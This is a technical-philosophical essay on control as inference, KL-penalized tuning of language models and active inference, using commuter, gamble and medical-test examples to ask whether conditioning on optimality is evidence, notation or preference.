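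GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to pick one good answer as an anchor and adjust the reward of every other good answer so that all of them end up equally probable. For an answer that was nine times rarer than an equally good anchor, this adds β log 9 to the reward. In tests on language models and models that design molecules, the change improved both quality and variety. The adjusted reward expresses a preference for variety, and it is hard to describe as evidence because the likelihood now depends on the prior and is designed to cancel it. A witness's report doesn't become stronger just because we thought it improbable beforehand.

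*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the model can make wrong answers less likely without penalty. On several sets of mathematics problems, this worked better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues support their reading by arguing that maximizing reward without the KL penalty ruins a language model, while other methods that minimize a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They conclude that minimizing a divergence explains why the usual method, maximizing reward with the KL penalty, succeeds.

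Later experience weakens the first half of this argument. Many developers now set β to zero when a program can check the answers. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used three small models to compare training only on a reward for correct answers with training only on the likelihood of answers under the original model. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, training on reward alone gave an accuracy of 66.9% on a standard set of mathematics problems. Training on likelihood alone reached 63.5% at its best but fell to 19.6% by the end, partly because short texts tend to have higher likelihoods. When they combined the two aims, a lower β gave better and more stable results. However, they measured the accuracy of single answers, whereas Korbak and colleagues were also concerned with fluency and variety.

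The match with Bayes' rule may also fail for the methods that developers use in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the original model. The paper expresses doubt that the formal result covers early stopping, but adds that a result about where training would eventually converge is only suggestive anyway. With three or more possible answers, many models lie at the same distance from the original, so stopping there doesn't guarantee that training has reached the posterior.

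One commenter on the blog post raises a more basic objection, that "the optimal action is not random", so a model should usually give whichever answer looks best. On this view, staying close to the original model is a useful hack that keeps a model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants ten different drafts should reward differences between drafts, since there is no reason to treat ordinary web text as the right standard of variety.

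Another commenter replies that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on some goals, such as telling the truth. The penalty that keeps a model close to existing text then limits how far it can exploit mistakes in the reward. If the aim is to predict the world well, the penalty also lets the developer interpret tuning as selecting part of what the original model already predicted. Korbak's side describes the disagreement as a choice between wanting a decision maker and a model of a distribution over texts.

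In our example, a policy that simply maximized reward would always give the higher-reward answer. If that answer scored higher only because the reward model overrated it, this policy would be wrong every time, while a model tuned at β = 1 would still give the routine answer 55% of the time.

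## Active inference and preferences written into the prior

In the Bayesian reading of language-model tuning, the prior describes what the model already writes and the reward supplies the likelihood. Active inference, a theory of behavior from neuroscience, puts the preference in the prior instead. An agent has a model that predicts what it will observe, and it acts to make those predictions come true. The agent's designer therefore encodes its preferences as expectations. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of a hungry rat. On this theory, the rat presses a lever because it expects to press it and expects not to be hungry later.

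The neuroscientist Karl Friston built active inference around variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to its observations. An agent can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs to fit what it observes, or by acting to change what it observes. A man whose model predicts a warm room can conclude that the room is cold or turn on the heating. In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced expected free energy, which scores a plan by the observations it is likely to produce, so that an agent can compare plans before acting.

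### One preference written two ways

Suppose the commuter gets a reward of 0 if she catches her train and −2 if she misses it. In control as inference, the probability of O = 1 is exp(0) = 1 if she catches it and exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 if she misses it. The rewards don't change her model of the roads, in which she has a 60% chance of catching the train by the main road and a 90% chance by the back road.

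Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, compare this with active inference, which has no optimality variable. The designer instead turns the rewards into a distribution over outcomes:

p̃(outcome) = exp(reward) / Z

The tilde marks a biased model, and Z is the sum of exp(reward) over the outcomes, here 1.14. The preferred distribution gives catching the train a probability of 0.88 and missing it 0.12. Unlike the probability of O = 1, these probabilities don't change if the designer subtracts 5 from both rewards. The 0.88 is not the actual probability of catching the train on either road, although it looks like a forecast.

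If the agent can observe the outcome directly, the expected free energy of a route is the KL divergence of the forecast from the preferred distribution. Rearranging gives

−KL divergence = expected reward + entropy of the outcome − log Z

Suppose the commuter also owns a bicycle, which always gets her to the station on time:

| Route | Chance of catching the train | Expected reward | KL divergence |
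|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.254 |
| Back road | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.002 |
| Bicycle | 1.0 | 0 | 0.127 |

Control as inference, with Levine's correction, ranks the bicycle first because it has the highest expected reward. Active inference ranks the back road first because its 90% is closer to the preferred 88% than the bicycle's 100% is. The entropy of the outcome gives the back road a bonus of 0.325, more than the 0.2 she expects to lose by missing trains. If missing a train cost more than 3.25, active inference would also rank the bicycle first. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* proves that this entropy term can make an agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of attempts, even if the agent knows the dynamics and the rewards.

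The two rankings agree when the outcome of every route is certain, since the entropy is then zero, or when the rewards are far enough apart for the entropy not to matter. Millidge and colleagues show that the objectives themselves become identical if the designer writes the preference into the probability of an observation given a state and control as inference treats the states as visible. The observation then serves as O. The drawback is that it no longer gives the agent any information about the state, because its probabilities represent how good each state is.

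### What each objective adds to reward

Millidge and colleagues break the two objectives into terms:

| Term | Control as inference | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for departing from the action prior | When choosing a policy | When choosing a policy |
| Penalty for ambiguous observations | When states are hidden | No |
| Bonus for information about hidden states | No | Yes |

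The ambiguity penalty in control as inference and the information bonus in active inference can favor opposite choices. Suppose traffic is equally likely to be light or heavy, and the commuter can check one of two apps before she leaves. The first reports the traffic correctly nine times in ten, and the second always displays "on time". Ambiguity is the entropy of the observation once the state is known, which is 0.325 nats for the first app and zero for the second. Taken alone, the penalty therefore favors the second app, although it reveals nothing about traffic. The bonus is the entropy of the observation before the state is known, minus the ambiguity. It is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats for the first app and zero for the second.

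Fully probabilistic design, which the control theorist Miroslav Kárný proposed in the 1990s, is a third way to write a preference. The designer specifies an ideal distribution over all states and actions, then looks for the policy that minimizes the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the ideal. If the ideal gives catching the train a probability of 0.88 and treats all routes alike, the routes have the KL divergences in the commuter's table. If the ideal is the true model reweighted by exp(reward), the best policy is Levine's corrected one, which minimizes the same divergence. The designer doesn't need to pretend that anyone has observed success or expects the ideal to happen. Millidge and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, with desired distributions over states, observations and actions.

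### Planning with a single free energy

In the earlier gamble, expected free energy favors the safe action. Apart from a constant, the safe action scores −3 and the risky one −9 + 0.325, or about −8.7. The agent forecasts each action's outcome with the true odds, then compares the forecast with its preferences.

This approach usually requires a program to score each plan separately or search a tree of them, which is slow in large problems. Researchers would rather minimize one free energy over whole trajectories with standard inference algorithms. But multiplying the model by the preferences and then minimizing its free energy is the same as conditioning on O = 1, so the optimism problem returns. This method also leaves out the bonus for gaining information.

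*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) restores the bonus by adding "epistemic priors" to the model. These factors make a plan more probable if it keeps several future states open, leads to clear observations, or helps the agent learn unknown features of its surroundings. Each factor depends on the posterior that the program is still computing, so they are not priors in the ordinary sense. The paper also calls "updated prior" a more accurate name than "posterior" for the result, since the planner has observed none of the future. The name is also more accurate for action probabilities given O = 1, because O is never observed.

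The method was first tested in a T-shaped maze. The reward was in one arm, and a cue off the direct route showed which one. In 200 attempts, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and always found the reward. Agents without them never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time. In a second maze, where moves could fail at random, the new method succeeded every time, compared with 94% for a tree search and 61% for a method that scores fixed plans. The fixed-plan method undervalued the cue because its scoring didn't account for the agent changing course after seeing it.

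A third task required the agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The epistemic priors made no difference, probably because the agent came across the key and the door as it moved around. It succeeded in 89% of attempts with the epistemic priors, 89% with only the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, and 4% with neither.

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) rewrites an earlier version of the epistemic priors as entropy terms added to an ordinary free energy. The paper reports no experiments, and the computational complexity of its algorithm grows with the square of the number of states. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues argue that these terms are not enough for planning, and add the planning correction. As in the gamble, the planner must also keep the dynamics at their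 true values to avoid optimism.

They compared the methods on three grid worlds, with 1,000 attempts each:

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and information | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, the agent doesn't know which rocks are good. It can check a rock with a noisy sensor, collect it for a gain or a loss, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. Only the agent with the information terms checked any rocks, and it retrieved 98.7% of the good ones. The others went straight to the exit, because collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average.

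The planners without information terms fail because they hold their beliefs about the rocks fixed while planning, so they can't account for how a check might change what they do next. A Bayes-optimal planner, like the one in the ten-action problem, would check a rock whenever the result was likely to earn enough extra reward. The information bonus is a substitute for that reasoning that takes less computation, and these results don't show that an agent must value information for its own sake. The experiments also never combine the information terms with an uncorrected planner, so they don't measure how much the planning correction contributes to active inference.

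### How quickly the bonus should fade

A bonus for information has to shrink as the agent learns, but *What Information Buys in Active Inference* finds that the usual bonus shrinks too fast. The expected information from trying an action falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of earlier tries, while the typical error in the action's estimated value falls only as 1/√n. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the bonus shrinks by a factor of 100 and the error by a factor of 10. An agent that was unlucky with the best action early on may therefore underestimate it by more than the bonus makes up for, and never try it again. Giving the bonus a larger constant weight only delays this problem.

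Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it to the range of possible values fixes the mismatch. The paper proves that the agent's total regret then grows only as the square root of the number of steps, if the agent's description of the states leaves out nothing important. With a fixed reward, this does not improve on older methods that base the bonus on visit counts.

When the goal keeps changing in response to what the agent has learned, a bonus tailored to one goal can fail badly, while information about the dynamics is useful for any goal. Information has this advantage only over tailored bonuses, since some older methods also protect against every goal at once. Curiosity about which observations each state produces can also mislead the agent into preferring a worse action simply because that action leads to many different observations. All these results are proofs, and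 the failures occur in problems that the paper constructs to produce them, so they are weak evidence of how often a practical agent would fail.

### Whether expectations can replace desires

Philosophers debate a similar replacement in theories of the mind. Predictive processing theories hold that the brain works by reducing errors in its predictions, and active inference is their account of action. The Brains Blog's *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) describes a standard worry about these theories, the dark room problem. A creature that only wanted to avoid prediction errors might settle in a dark, quiet corner, where its predictions of darkness, silence and no food would all come true.

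Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, considers this a serious problem. He argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. He also objects to versions of the theory that equate what we perceive with the brain's best prediction. Taken literally, they imply that we reach a goal by first hallucinating that we have already reached it.

Clark's *Beyond desire?* (2019) answers that desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which bring about action. A single construct then serves as both belief and desire. Clark developed this answer with Friston and another colleague. *Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, argues that an agent leaves the dark room because its predictions are optimistic. Its body predicts adequate blood sugar even in a famine, so the agent looks for food. Whether a mismatch changes the prediction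 or the world depends on the prediction's "precision", the confidence placed in it relative to the evidence. For example, a child who sees herself as a math whiz may revise that prediction when she does badly.

In their description, planning as inference "firmly assumes the observation (fulfillment) of the desired outcomes" and infers the behavior that would produce them. Setting O = 1 makes the same supposition. They also attribute confidence in it to the agent, but a planner can suppose success without being confident of it.

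Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply that the appeal to optimism reintroduces desires, because to be optimistic is to predict what one wants. One person's optimistic prediction is a feast, and another's is a day of solitary meditation. They also give an example in which a prediction and a wish conflict. A woman going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she asks her friends to watch her. If predictions fulfilled themselves, hers would make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect the same, would encourage her.

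Yon and colleagues argue that one state can't represent both that my hand is at my side and that I want it to be holding a mug. A prediction strong enough to move the hand must outweigh the evidence of where the hand is. Yet people can watch their own reach and correct it if something disturbs it. People with addictions can also expect a drug to be unpleasant and still crave it. *Active inference and speech motor control* repeats the objection for speech, since speakers also monitor and correct themselves.

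*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) defends the predictive view by arguing that the brain gives priority to some predictions, called "first priors". Priority may explain which prediction prevails when two conflict, but not how one prediction could represent both where the hand is and where it should be.

The Humean view, named after David Hume, is that beliefs alone never motivate action. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, argues that the two sides overlook a difference between two versions of the theory. The older version relies on optimistic predictions and has the problems that its critics describe. The newer version, which uses expected free energy, stores the agent's preferences in a table, usually labeled C, separate from its beliefs about how the world works. An agent that prefers red but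 finds only blue around it can learn to expect blue and still prefer red. The paper concludes that the entries in C are desires, even though the technical papers call them prior beliefs.

A separate table is not enough if the agent updates both tables in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations in which an agent learned its preferences from how often it observed each outcome. When it met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek obstacles. They compare the agent to a visitor in Italy who orders at random, happens to eat spaghetti most often, and concludes that spaghetti is what he likes.

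### What follows for a separate optimality variable

Control as inference already separates value from forecasts. Suppose the woman going out drinks too much on 80% of evenings when she takes her bank card and 20% when she leaves it at home. With a reward of 0 for a moderate evening and −2 for drinking too much, taking the card has an expected reward of −1.6 and leaving it has −0.4. She should leave it at home, and expecting to drink too much does not make her more likely to do so. If she stopped minding hangovers, a designer could change the reward without changing either probability.

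Conditioning on O ends the separation between forecast and value. Given that she takes the card and O = 1, the probability of a moderate evening rises from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.14), or about 65%. If she used that figure as a forecast, she would make the mistake that critics find in optimistic predictions, even though her model has a separate variable for value. The philosophers' objections therefore support Levine's correction as well as the separate variable.

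They don't make O a belief about the world. Her record of past evenings should change the 80% forecast, but it gives her no reason to change how bad she considers drinking too much. As in the spaghetti case, if a program estimated the probability of O = 1 from how often each outcome occurred, O would become another forecast, and the agent would aim for whatever usually happened.

An active inference agent with a separate table of preferences can likewise distinguish what it expects from what it prefers. Calling the table a prior doesn't make its entries forecasts, just as calling O = 1 an observation doesn't make it evidence. The two approaches still differ in the added terms, which can lead the commuter to take the back road when she owns a bicycle that never fails.

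## Evidence, notation or preference

An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Bayesian updating into two stages. First, a person's probability for some piece of evidence jumps to one without any calculation. A commuter, for example, sees that her train is at the platform and doesn't have to infer it from her other beliefs. She then conditions on that evidence to find out what it implies about the traffic. Control as inference skips the first stage and conditions on O = 1 without observing it.

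### Evidence that arrives every time

If O = 1 were evidence, an agent couldn't know in advance that it would receive it. In the gamble with a safe and a risky action, each action starts with a probability of 0.5, and O = 1 at both steps has a probability of 0.075. Suppose the agent were about to receive a real signal that reported whether this had happened. A "yes" would raise the probability of the risky action to 0.668, and a "no" would lower it to 0.486. Weighting each result by how often it would occur gives

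0.075 × 0.668 + 0.925 × 0.486 ≈ 0.5

which is where the agent started. This always holds for real evidence, because an agent that expected to become more confident on average should be more confident already. A planner that conditions on O = 1 moves to 0.668 every time, and its designer can predict this before running it.

A defender of the evidence reading could make a weaker claim. People often learn something without being able to say exactly what they observed, and statisticians have rules for such cases. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares the two main rules using a medical test. One person in 100 has a disease. The test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of those who don't, so a positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15% and a negative one lowers it to about 0.1%. A doctor glimpses the result in the dark and is 80% sure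 that it was positive.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule takes the 80% as the doctor's new probability that the test was positive, and averages the two possible conclusions:

0.8 × 0.154 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.12

Pearl's method, virtual evidence, takes the 80% as a measure of how strongly the glimpse favors a positive result over a negative one, which is four to one. Only about 6% of tests are positive, so after the glimpse the probability of a positive result is still only 20%:

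0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.03

Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting beliefs to fit a new state of affairs, and Pearl's rule as adding new evidence to existing beliefs. The two rules give the same answer when the doctor is certain of the result.

Conditioning on O = 1 has the same mathematical form as virtual evidence. A program that uses virtual evidence needs only likelihood ratios, and the reward supplies them. If one trajectory's total reward is 2 higher than another's, the program behaves as though evidence favored the first by a ratio of exp(2), or about 7.4 to one.

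But some event must still have prompted the update. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, add an explicit variable for the underlying observation to both rules, and argue that even with Jeffrey's, "some evidence must have given rise to" the new probabilities. Virtual evidence allows the doctor to leave her glimpse in the dark undescribed, but if she had never looked, she would have no reason to use four to one. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* likewise calculates the expected benefit of virtual evidence by averaging over the different pieces of it that an agent might receive, whereas with O there is only ever one piece to receive.

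The best candidate for a real event behind O = 1 is the designer's instruction to the program to assume success. The designer did give that instruction, but would have given it whichever action the agent was going to take. The likelihood ratio between the actions is therefore one to one, and as Jacobs notes, we learn nothing from updating on a uniform likelihood.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't help either, because it needs a new probability for O = 1 from an outside source. The only one available in the gamble is the model's prediction of 0.075, and updating on that returns the probability of the risky action to 0.5.

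### From supposing success to acting

A planner can suppose that O = 1 without having learned it. Eva and colleagues point out that in 1763 Thomas Bayes explained conditional probability in terms of supposition, writing of the probability of a second event "on the supposition the first happens".

The supposition is legitimate even though nobody believes it. *Supposition and statistical models* discusses an argument by the philosopher Sprenger about models that scientists know to be false. A statistician may assume that coin tosses are exactly independent, and climate scientists rely on much less realistic idealizations. They can still ask how probable their data would be if the model were true, and Sprenger holds that supposing it true is what justifies the answer. A planner is equally justified in computing which actions are probable given O = 1.

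However, only the "didn't" kind of supposition favors some actions over others. Eva and colleagues represent the "hadn't" kind by a rule called imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world where the supposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. O has no effect on anything else in Levine's model, so the world most similar to a failed attempt has the same action and the same bad outcome, but O is 1. Each action therefore keeps its prior probability, just as it would if someone set O from outside.

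Even then, the result is a conclusion about what the agent probably did, and the agent needs a reason to do it. If a man deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket supposes that he wins, he should be certain that he bought one. This inference is valid whatever the price or odds, but it doesn't show that he should buy a ticket. It shows that he must buy one if he has already settled on winning whatever the price. To decide, he has to compare what is likely to happen if he buys a ticket with what is likely to happen if he doesn't.

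Several results fill this gap in particular cases, all by comparing consequences. Shachter and Peot proved that with equal priors and a linear scale, the action most probable given success also has the highest expected utility. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that an agent that copies its own successes succeeds at least as often as before. Once Levine holds the dynamics fixed, control as inference also maximizes an objective, expected reward plus entropy. The agent then has a reason to follow the resulting policy because it scores best on that objective. It would have the same reason if the designer had written down the objective directly and never mentioned success.

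### What deletion leaves in place

Many researchers would not be troubled by this, because they have only ever seen O as a device. The 2021 doctoral thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* calls it a "dummy variable". Tolpin writes of "fictitious observations or optimality variables". *Follow the Winners* summarizes the method without such a variable, as using exponentiated rewards to tilt a prior distribution over trajectories towards high returns. Rawat calls the framework computation, not statistical inference, and compares it to a mathematical language that reveals connections between algorithms without deriving them from first principles.

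Replacing O with weights gives the same policy. This supports reading O as notation, but doesn't by itself rule out that O is evidence. Jacobs shows that Pearl's method also works without the extra node, by attaching a number between 0 and 1 to each possible test result. The doctor's glimpse is still evidence when a programmer stores it this way. To tell whether a set of weights represents evidence, we have to know where the numbers came from.

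The weights also carry choices that matter. Suppose a designer grades two actions 4 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, and never mentions optimality:

| Rule for choosing | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| Always take the higher grade | 1.00 |
| Weights equal to the grades, equal priors | 0.80 |
| Exponential weights, equal priors | 0.95 |
| Exponential weights, prior of 0.1 for the better action | 0.69 |

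A designer who asks for the highest expected grade plus entropy has chosen the third rule, whether or not she writes an exponential. Tolpin's method has no optimality variable but still uses the exponential. O is therefore notation, but it stands for a particular set of weights that someone still has to justify.

Rawat likens control as inference to random utility, a model of consumer choice that uses the same exponential formula. Economists defend their use of the formula by observation. If it predicts that 95% of shoppers will buy the better product and only 70% do, the economist has to revise the model or its estimates. Rawat distinguishes this "inference culture" in economics, which tries to understand the world, from a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which tries to act in it. In control, a designer who computes a probability of 0.95 for the better action has the agent choose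 that action 95% of the time. The agent's behavior then matches the formula even if the formula suits the task badly, so watching the agent can't test the choice of weights.

In some control problems, the weights do represent an observation. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (Hammoud, 2026) discusses methods that combine a model of a system, such as the atmosphere, with noisy measurements. Researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning for this, and Hammoud warns of the temptation to call the results exact posteriors when the methods don't compute posteriors.

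Suppose the sea is equally likely to be at 14 or 16 degrees, and a buoy reads 15.5. The buoy's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree. The log-likelihood of the reading is then −4.5 if the sea is at 14 degrees and −0.5 if it is at 16, leaving out a constant shared by both. A controller that uses these numbers as rewards, with a temperature parameter of 1, gives 16 degrees a probability of 0.98, which is the Bayesian posterior. If the designer instead uses minus the size of the error as the reward, the rewards are −1.5 and −0.5, and the probability of 16 degrees is 0.73, which might be useful for some purpose but isn't the posterior.

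Hammoud proves that control with a KL penalty reproduces the posterior only under several conditions. The uncontrolled system must match the prior, the cost must be minus the log-likelihood of the actual observations, and the temperature must be right. Some available policy must also be able to produce the posterior, a condition that often fails when the dynamics are random. The second condition matters most for O. In the buoy example, the instrument's errors determine the likelihood, whereas in Levine's tutorial the designer can choose any reward.

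### Turning probabilities into utilities

P(O = 1) in a given state and action depends only on the reward, the temperature and an arbitrary constant. If a flood makes a back road slower, the dynamics change, but P(O = 1) for an on-time arrival stays the same. We would expect a preference to behave this way.

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, provide a more general basis for treating a probability as a preference. They start with the probabilities of the things an agent might do, and look for a rule that converts each one into a utility. They require three properties:

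1. Utilities are real numbers.
2. Utilities add up, apart from a constant. The utility of drinking coffee and eating a croissant is the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given the coffee, minus the constant.
3. A more probable event has a higher utility than a less probable one.

To see where these lead, set the constant to zero. Suppose an agent drinks coffee on half of all mornings and eats a croissant on half of its coffee mornings. It does both with probability 1/4. The two steps have the same probability and so the same utility, and the utility of doing both is their sum. Squaring a probability therefore doubles its utility. This reverses the pattern behind Levine's exponential, where adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and Ortega and Braun conclude that

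U = α log P + β

where α is any positive number and β is the constant. Solving for P gives exp((U − β)/α), which is Levine's exponential with α as the temperature. If we apply the rule to O, the utility of O = 1 in a given state and action is the reward, up to a constant.

The argument depends mainly on the third axiom, which is easy to doubt. Ortega and Braun suggest that one event may be more probable than another because it is more desirable. That is plausible for deliberate choices but not for accidents. For example, a driver who stalls her car once a month and hits a gatepost once in ten years doesn't stall it because she wants to. O avoids this difficulty because the designer makes its probability rise with the reward.

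### Prior and reward trading places

Ortega and Braun's rule applies to the action prior as well. An agent that already behaves in some way has an initial utility, Uᵢ, equal to α log Pᵢ + β. When a designer adds a target utility, U*, the two simply add up, and the agent's final behavior is

P(a) ∝ Pᵢ(a) × exp(U*(a)/α)

This is the familiar posterior, with the prior now counted as a utility too. It creates a problem for anyone who wants to read preferences off behavior. Suppose a program takes the main road on 75% of days and the back road on the rest. At a temperature of 1, three designers could have produced it as follows:

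| Prior for the main road | Reward for the main road minus reward for the back road | Resulting probability of the main road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.75 |

The first designer rewards the main road, the second is indifferent, and the third tries to move the program off it. The three programs behave identically, so behavior alone can't show which designer made which program. The axioms give a unique utility for each final probability, up to α and β, but they don't divide that utility between a prior and a reward.

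Changing the temperature does reveal the difference. If each designer halves the temperature and leaves the prior and reward alone, the programs take the main road on 90%, 75% and 50% of days, because the reward counts for twice as much while the prior counts for the same. The division into prior and reward therefore affects how a program would behave if somebody altered it, even though it doesn't affect the program's present behavior.

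Sometimes the division also has a factual basis, because the prior can be measured. The developers of a language model can run the original model and measure how often it gives each answer, so they aren't free to choose the prior afterwards. The commuter's habits could likewise come from a diary. But a designer who uses the prior to penalize strong motor commands has no such record.

Ortega and Braun offer another interpretation, in which the prior is the agent's initial behavior rather than a wish or a forecast. They developed the theory for agents that may lack the resources to compute the best action. Moving away from the initial behavior uses resources, and α sets how much utility each unit of resources is worth. As α falls to zero, resource use stops counting against utility, and the agent maximizes expected utility. On this view, the third program may take the main road so often because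 changing its behavior takes a lot of resources, even though it would be better off on the back road.

### Shopping lists and detectives

Philosophers have another way to distinguish preferences from beliefs, called direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote its best-known illustration, from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in the man's shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs resemble the record, because they should fit the world, and desires resemble the list.

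Michael Smith turned this into a test of how mental states behave. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive it and to dispose the person to bring p about.

Suppose a program plans the commuter's journeys by conditioning on O = 1 at every step, and the back road makes her late four days in a row. If the program learns from experience, it lowers its estimate of 90% for that road, so the estimate resembles the detective's record. But it doesn't revise O = 1. The next morning, it again assumes that every step will be optimal and looks for actions that would make this likely. O = 1 therefore behaves as a desire should on Smith's test, because it persists after failure and guides action.

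The survival of O = 1 is weak support for this conclusion on its own, because the program cannot observe that O = 0. A late arrival has a low reward, but under Levine's formula any step with a finite reward could still have been "optimal". Suppositions also survive contrary evidence. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that Kennedy reached home safely doesn't drop the supposition when shown a newspaper report of his death. The second half of Smith's test is more informative, because the program uses O = 1 to choose a road, whereas supposing that Kennedy got home doesn't lead anyone to act.

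Sobel and Copp argue that the test fails for people. They describe Fred, who is sure that it won't rain and stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. His belief survives the appearance, but that doesn't make it a wish. No appearance could shake Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Sue supports a football team only while it is winning. Her desire for it to win disappears when it starts to lose, but it was still a desire.

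They trace these failures to a dilemma about what the person perceives. A driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to believe that the road is wet, because she knows about the illusion. So an appearance removes a belief only if the person accepts it as accurate. But accepting it means believing it, so the test uses the idea of belief to explain what a belief is.

One response is to make the test normative, so that it concerns what ought to change rather than what tends to change. *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts Smith's version with one by Tenenbaum, on which reasoning about what is true and reasoning about what to do have different proper aims. Anscombe's story also seems normative, since it concerns where the mistake lies. Sobel and Copp reply that if we say beliefs ought to be true while desires need only be satisfied, we have assumed the difference we wanted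 to explain. The same difficulty arises for O. Someone who already regards O = 1 as evidence will say that a bad journey makes "this step was optimal" false, while someone who already regards it as a preference will say that the journey leaves an aim unsatisfied.

With a program, though, we can check which quantities change in response to data without first defining belief. In the commuter's planner, journeys change the estimates for the two roads but not the rewards. A language model's reward model does change with data, because developers fit it to people's choices between answers and should refit it if judges start to prefer shorter ones. It therefore records other people's preferences, much as the detective's notes record somebody else's shopping, but it serves as a shopping list when developers use it to tune a language model.

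### Whose preference it is

The planner in this example computes with O = 1 each morning, but many trained agents don't. Soft actor-critic's equations don't contain O, and after training, the actor network can choose actions without the critics. A critic would be a poor match for O anyway, because it resembles a belief: it estimates how much reward will follow an action, and training lowers the estimate when the results are worse than predicted. The reward itself normally comes from the designer's code, outside the networks. If no part of the trained agent corresponds to O, then O = 1 describes how the designer thought about the task, and the preference it encodes is the designer's.

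Suppose one program, a planner, works out the commuter's route each morning, and another, a stored policy, follows a table of instructions that the planner computed last year. With the original toll of 2, the back road scored 7 and the main road 6. With equal priors, a temperature of 1 and Levine's correction, both programs take the back road on 73% of days. When the toll rises to 4 and the designer enters the new figure in the planner, the planner takes the back road on only 27% of days. The stored policy still takes it on 73%, because it contains no number for the toll or for the value of catching the train. To update it, the designer would have to compute a new table.

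A stored policy may still have preferences of some kind. If its table covers every junction, it will steer the commuter back towards the station after a wrong turn, which is much of what Smith requires of a desire. Ortega and Braun go further and assign utilities to any agent whose behavior has probabilities. Such a preference would belong to the policy as a whole, and it needn't match the designer's reward. The program that takes the main road on 75% of days could have come from a designer who favored that road or from one trying to discourage its use.

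A large network might also develop an internal estimate of how likely it is to succeed, and researchers could look for one to learn about the agent. But that estimate wouldn't be O = 1, because it should fall when the commuter meets a traffic jam, while the planner assumes O = 1 throughout the trip.
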